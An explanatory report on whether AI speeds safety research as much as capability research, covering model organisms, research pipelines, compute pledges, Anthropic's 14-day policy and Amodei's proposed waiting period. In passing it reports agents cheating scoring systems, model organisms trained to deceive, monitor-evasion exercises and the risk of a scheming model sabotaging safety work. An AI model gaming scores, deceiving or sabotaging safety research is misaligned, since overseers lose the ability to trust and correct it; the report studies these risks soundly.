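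These companies also depend on software they do not control. Anthropic says the open-source projects it scans underpin much of its own infrastructure, and it has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts. Since it learns of the flaws first, it could in principle protect its own copies while the maintainers work on a patch. A rival AI company that uses the same library may not know about the flaw.

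The worst flaw also matters more to an AI company than the average one. An attacker who wants a model's weights needs only one way in, and the company cannot patch a stolen copy. Some ways in do not involve flawed code. Anthropic therefore advises organisations to rely on protections that work even when a patch comes late, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs.

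No AI company appears to publish how many serious flaws it finds in its own systems or how long it takes to fix them. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether AI has made model weights harder to steal or has mainly given the companies' security engineers more code to protect.

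## Ways to shift the balance towards safety

The balance between safety and capability work depends partly on what people choose to do. They can rework safety problems so that AI is better at solving them, give safety researchers more chips or earlier access to new models, or slow capability research. Most of these proposals are recent, and few have been properly tested.

### Making safety problems measurable

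Wehner forecasts that safety research will lag behind capability research, mainly because its results are hard to check. He therefore wants researchers to turn more safety problems into ones with a score they can improve. One way is to build a *model organism*, a model that researchers train to have a fault, such as deceiving its users. They know what the fault is, so they can score any method for finding or removing it. Another way is to simulate a workplace where one team tries to get attacks past a monitor and another team improves the monitor.

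Even partial success would help, because each point added to safety's average feedback rating raises its overall score in the forecast by 0.29 (2.5 ÷ 8.6), which removes almost a quarter of capability's lead of 1.24.

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, in which agents worked towards benchmark scores on ten faults, comes closest to a trial. Agents might game the score. Model organisms are also limited because their faults are planted, and a method that finds planted deception every time might still miss deception that a model picked up by accident in training. Measurable problems are therefore most useful for faults that researchers already understand well enough to imitate.

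### Preparing research pipelines

Wehner is most enthusiastic about building tools for automated safety research now, before models are good enough to make full use of them. A team would set up software that gives an agent a research question, data and chips, then runs its experiments and scores the results. When a better model came out, the team could switch to it and benefit within days. Wehner also wants safety researchers to write detailed research proposals, so an agent needs fewer ideas, and to publish their working notes and failed experiments, so models can learn from them.

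Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar proposal in March 2025. They suggest first building tools for tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and that current models can almost do. The next model may make such a tool obsolete, but they think it can still be worth building if it helps during a critical period.

Anthropic's automated alignment researchers ran on pipelines of this kind, and anyone can plug a newer model into the published code. A scoring system takes longer to get right than an archive of training data, because agents keep finding ways to cheat it, as they did in Anthropic's April experiment. One reader of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reasonably doubted that training data needed much preparation, since most organisations already keep their old drafts and meeting notes and could hand them over once the models were ready.

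### Protective applications

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's main proposal extends beyond research to speeding up AI applications that would help society cope with extreme dangers. Some, such as forecasting and fact-checking systems, would help people understand what is coming. Others would help people cooperate. For example, two countries might agree to slow down AI development if an AI inspector could check compliance without leaking their secrets. A third group would target particular dangers. For instance, software could screen orders for genetic material to stop someone from making a pandemic virus.

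Companies will probably build many of these applications eventually, but a few months could decide whether a protective tool is ready before the danger arrives. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest collecting specialised data, designing benchmarks, persuading the people who control compute, and removing obstacles that have nothing to do with AI, such as a confusing interface. They thought around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focused on this.

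In Project Glasswing, a large trial of one such application, the model found flaws much faster than maintainers patched them. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had warned that the obstacle might be outside the AI, as it was here.

The reader who doubted the need to prepare data would put the share closer to 5% than 30%. He expected forecasting and negotiation tools to find paying customers without help, and thought most of the effort should go into automating safety research, which companies have less reason to fund. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt replied that even a short head start is valuable, and that the most useful versions of these tools may not be the most profitable. They also acknowledge that tools for cooperation could help a small group seize power.

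### New models for safety teams first

When a company finishes a new model, its capability researchers usually start using it at once. Wehner suggests that the company could apply the model only to safety research for the first month, so that safety researchers would temporarily have a better tool than capability researchers.

Anthropic is now trying a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the model during that time, according to *AI*, a newsletter post on the company's plans (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic announced the policy on 30 November 2026, so there are no results yet.

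The main objection is that developers know least about their newest model. A scheming model would have more reason to sabotage safety research than any other work, and this policy would assign it safety research first. Safety teams could reduce the risk by starting with work that is easy to check, such as finding software flaws, while they test the model.

### Reserved compute

Wehner would also like companies to commit a fixed share of their compute to automated safety research. This would matter more as AI took over research, because a company could then redirect its research just by reallocating compute.

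The best-known pledge of this kind failed. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that it had never received anything close to 20%.

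Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the compute it set aside would soon have become a small share of its total. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, sets aside 20 for safety, and triples its total every year, which is roughly how fast OpenAI's compute budget grew from 2025 to 2026. The 20 units are less than 7% of the total after one year and about 2% after two. A pledge meant to preserve the balance has to be a share of current compute, and someone outside the company has to be able to check it.

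The shortage of safety researchers also limits what a team can do with more compute, at least until agents can do more of the work.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

Other proposals would slow capability research. Some companies have set thresholds for when AI's help with research becomes dangerous. According to Cotra, Anthropic's policy since July 2026 has set the threshold at the company observing or expecting capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that AI doing the research caused the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

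In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR's assessment found that progress had roughly doubled, which Cotra took to mean that Anthropic had already met the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it did meet the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

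Other companies define their thresholds differently. Chan and colleagues explain that OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement applies to a model as useful as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind recommends strong security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. All these thresholds measure how much AI speeds up AI research, so crossing one does not show whether safety research is keeping pace with capability work.

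### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a limit on AI improving AI, and powers to hold back models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable.

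The limit on AI improving AI would be a waiting period. After training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

The benefit of waiting depends on what the company does in the meantime. If it moves enough staff and compute to triple the pace of safety work, a 75-day wait yields as much safety work as 225 days at the old pace. If it triples the staff but leaves compute unchanged, safety work goes only 2.4 times as fast, and the wait yields about 180 days' worth. This uses the earlier formula for research progress, with a safety exponent of 0.8 (3^0.8 = 2.4).

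Capability research also continues during the wait, because researchers still have the previous model. Suppose they work at 60% of the pace the new model would allow. The table counts safety work in days at its old pace and capability work in days at the pace the new model would allow.

| What the company does for 75 days | Safety work done | Capability work done |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing different | 75 days | 75 days |
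| Waits, but moves nobody | 75 days | 45 days |
| Moves staff and compute, but does not wait | 225 days | Less than 75 days |
| Both | 225 days | Less than 45 days |

The extra safety work comes entirely from the staff and compute moved to safety, which the company could move without waiting. But moving them during a wait takes less away from capability work, since capability researchers have less to do while they cannot use the best model.

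### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has taken several steps without waiting for a law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has reassigned dozens of people from capability research to alignment, security and safeguards. More than 100 others are now making the same move, including some senior leaders of capability work. The transfer is clearly large compared with the about 40 technical safety staff McAleese counted at Anthropic in September 2025, though his count was rough and is now out of date. It shifts the balance both by adding people to safety work and by removing them from capability research.

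The company also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic move people to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He did not publish how serious the issues were.

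The AI Futures Project has used a model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results, which are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
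| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The first row is based on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland expects the six-week postponement of pretraining to delay dangerous capabilities by only 2–3 days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the delay. Other research continues during the wait, so the company has better methods when the training run starts. The postponement is probably worth more for the safety work done in the meantime than for the delay in dangerous capabilities.

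Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He would also prefer to limit the compute that companies may use for AI research, because it is so hard to judge whether a particular model is safe enough to use.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14 days. If six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop, six 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He points out that this assumes no progress during the waits. He argues that a company that believes it might destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

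### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. When Amodei proposed mandatory testing of advanced models in June 2026, Axios predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, is one of the most prominent critics. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without asking for anything in return. He thinks liability for harmful products, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline them, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. After Amodei's November essay, he objected to a proposed cutoff at 10²⁵ FLOPs of computation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed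 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued the leading models use about a hundred times more, so the rules would burden smaller developers and favour rich ones.

Some people who want regulation share the suspicion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls it foolish to say that AI needs no rules, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

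Amodei's reply is in the terms of his proposal. Parekh notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports two other terms: states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for the opposite terms.

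This is a good answer on the waiting period, because only a leading company has a significantly more capable model to hold back, so it would bear most of the burden. Sacks's objection to the cutoff is stronger. Risk assessments and outside audits take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's, and a law with a cutoff at a hundredth of the leading models' compute could protect Anthropic from competition even if nobody at Anthropic intended it to.

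### Spillover into capability research

Almost any tool that helps safety researchers could help capability researchers too. A pipeline that runs alignment experiments can also run experiments to improve a model's coding. Wehner calls this a significant risk, but still expects tools built for safety to help safety much more than capabilities.

The amount of spillover that is tolerable depends on timing. Suppose a dangerous capability is 24 months away and the safeguard against it is 30 months away. If a new tool makes safety research 1.5 times as fast, the safeguard arrives after 20 months.

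| Effect of the tool on capability research | Danger arrives after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | Safeguard leads by 4 months |
| 1.1 times as fast | 21.8 months | Safeguard leads by 1.8 months |
| 1.2 times as fast | 20 months | Both arrive together |
| 1.5 times as fast | 16 months | Danger leads by 4 months |

Without the tool, the danger would have arrived 6 months before the safeguard. Even with complete spillover, the tool shortens this gap, but the gap starts 8 months sooner, when governments and companies have had less time to prepare.

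Some tools built for safety research help capability research much more than others. A benchmark for flattery is of little use to someone who wants a more capable model, while a general system for planning experiments is useful to capability researchers too. The effect also depends on what capability researchers already have. AI companies build their own research agents and run them on far more compute than outsiders can afford, so they would probably gain little from a small nonprofit's pipeline. A pipeline built inside a company is more likely to spread to its capability teams.

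Chan and colleagues describe a less obvious spillover. If AI speeds up safety research more than capability research, people may conclude that safety is under control and take more risks. A safety team's success could lead its company to release models sooner, which would offset some of the team's safety gains.

### Competitors who do not wait

A company that slows down alone may fall behind, and then the most advanced models will come from companies that take less care. Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own figure is 14, a difference The Straits Times attributes to pressure from competitors and investors.

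Amodei would address domestic competition with a law that binds every leading company. He also relies on what he calls a "race to the top", in which good practices attract staff and customers, so other companies copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz finds this clever, but objects that Anthropic leads by building ever more powerful models, so its rivals copy that too.

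An American law would not bind China. According to Parekh, Amodei thinks the American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would shorten that lead by about 2 months by the time AI could fully automate AI research, and by 3.5 to 5 months by the time it could do most office work. The United States could probably stay ahead despite this wait, but not despite the years of delay that Lifland considers necessary. He therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research, to show China that the United States is serious, followed by negotiations on an international slowdown. If those failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

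The risk from competitors is therefore a strong argument against a long slowdown by one company or country, but a weak one against a short wait. It is weaker still against moving staff from capability to safety work, because a company can do that gradually and reverse it.

### Safety work now or later

If AI will soon do most safety research, the work people do today may hardly matter. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel contrasts two ways of thinking about this in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*.

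In the additive model, making AI safe takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. Suppose people can do 10 units of research before AI takes over the work, and AI will then do 1,000. If people double their effort now, the total rises from 1,010 to 1,020, about 1%. They would do better to prepare to get safe and useful research out of the AI.

In the multiplicative model, people direct the AI's research and judge its results, so the value of that research depends on how well they understand the problem. If people have 10 units of understanding, and each unit lets them get 100 units of useful research out of AI, the total is 1,000, and doubling their understanding doubles the total to 2,000. On this view, safety research done today is some of the most valuable there will ever be, partly because it trains the people who will later supervise AI.

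One commenter thought that human expertise would not limit AI research for long, but that a more serious limit would be that nobody dared to use the strongest models because they could not oversee them well enough. He would therefore work on oversight now, which would also help with every other safety problem. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that nobody can scientifically estimate how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so people cannot tell whether better oversight has made a stronger model safe to use, and finding out would take basic research. The commenter suggested relying on whether a company's safety team is as worried about the stronger model as about the weaker one. This is easier to find out, but it is only as reliable as the team's judgement.

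The evidence on automated research supports the additive model for problems with a measurable score and the multiplicative model for problems that depend on judgement. When Anthropic's agents worked on faults that benchmarks could measure, starting from an experienced researcher's idea made little difference. When the task was to choose between research proposals without a score, experienced researchers agreed with one another far more often than the best AI models agreed with them. In such cases, the researchers' judgement would multiply the value of whatever the AI produced. Another commenter similarly found language models useful only for questions he could almost answer already.

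The commenter who favoured oversight listed two other kinds of work to do now. One is work that AI will be slow to speed up, such as policy and conceptual research. The other is research that could, after a few years, make a hard-to-automate problem easy to automate. Both seem sensible under either model.

In the additive model, the timing of a slowdown also matters. A 75-day delay allows 75 days of safety work at today's pace, but the equivalent of 225 days once AI has tripled that pace. Someone who can slow capability research only once should therefore wait until AI has greatly sped up safety work, but if they wait too long, the dangerous capability will arrive before they act.

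### Measuring the gap

Checking whether any of these measures is working requires comparing safety and capability teams. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for AI's role in research, four of which could reveal a gap between safety and capability work.

| Metric | What a gap would look like | What companies publish |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks (no. 1) | Scores rise faster on capability tasks than on safety tasks | Many scores, mostly on software engineering |
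| Trials of people with AI, people alone and AI alone (no. 2) | AI saves capability researchers more time | No trial that compares the two fields |
| Staff surveys (no. 6) | Capability teams report larger gains | Anthropic's averages, not split by team |
| Number and seniority of researchers (no. 11) | Capability teams grow faster than safety teams | No breakdown by team |

Chan and colleagues recommend the first three for measuring how much AI helps each field, and consider the first and the surveys the easiest to start with. The first needs more test tasks for safety and security research before it can be used for a fair comparison. The fourth measures how many people do the work, which outsiders can partly estimate from sites such as LinkedIn.

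The compute metric (no. 12) from Chan and colleagues divides compute by activity, such as pre-training, evaluation and running agents, so a company could report all of it without revealing how much went to safety. Anthropic's estimate of 6% for one week in July is closer to what is needed. Tracking how researchers spend their time (no. 8) would show how much of each job AI can speed up, but only if companies reported the results by team.

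No leading company appears to publish any of these measures in a form that compares safety with capability research. Chan and colleagues suggest four metrics for confidential reporting to governments: AI's part in major decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, compute, and the share of research spending that goes to it. None of these compares the productivity of safety and capability teams, so following this advice would not necessarily fill the gap.

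Companies might also have reasons to report misleading figures. Chan and colleagues worry that a company could understate how much of its research is done by AI because it fears government intervention. They suggest letting outside organisations run the surveys with a standard method. The independent evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every frontier company could run them, if the companies let them publish the results by team.

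Most of the metrics also record automation that has already happened, so a gap might become visible only when little time is left to respond. Chan and colleagues add that a single task only people can do may hold back a whole field. When AI learns to do that task, research could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely change. If AI learns the last such task in capability research before the last one in safety research, even a company that tracks all 14 metrics may get little warning.
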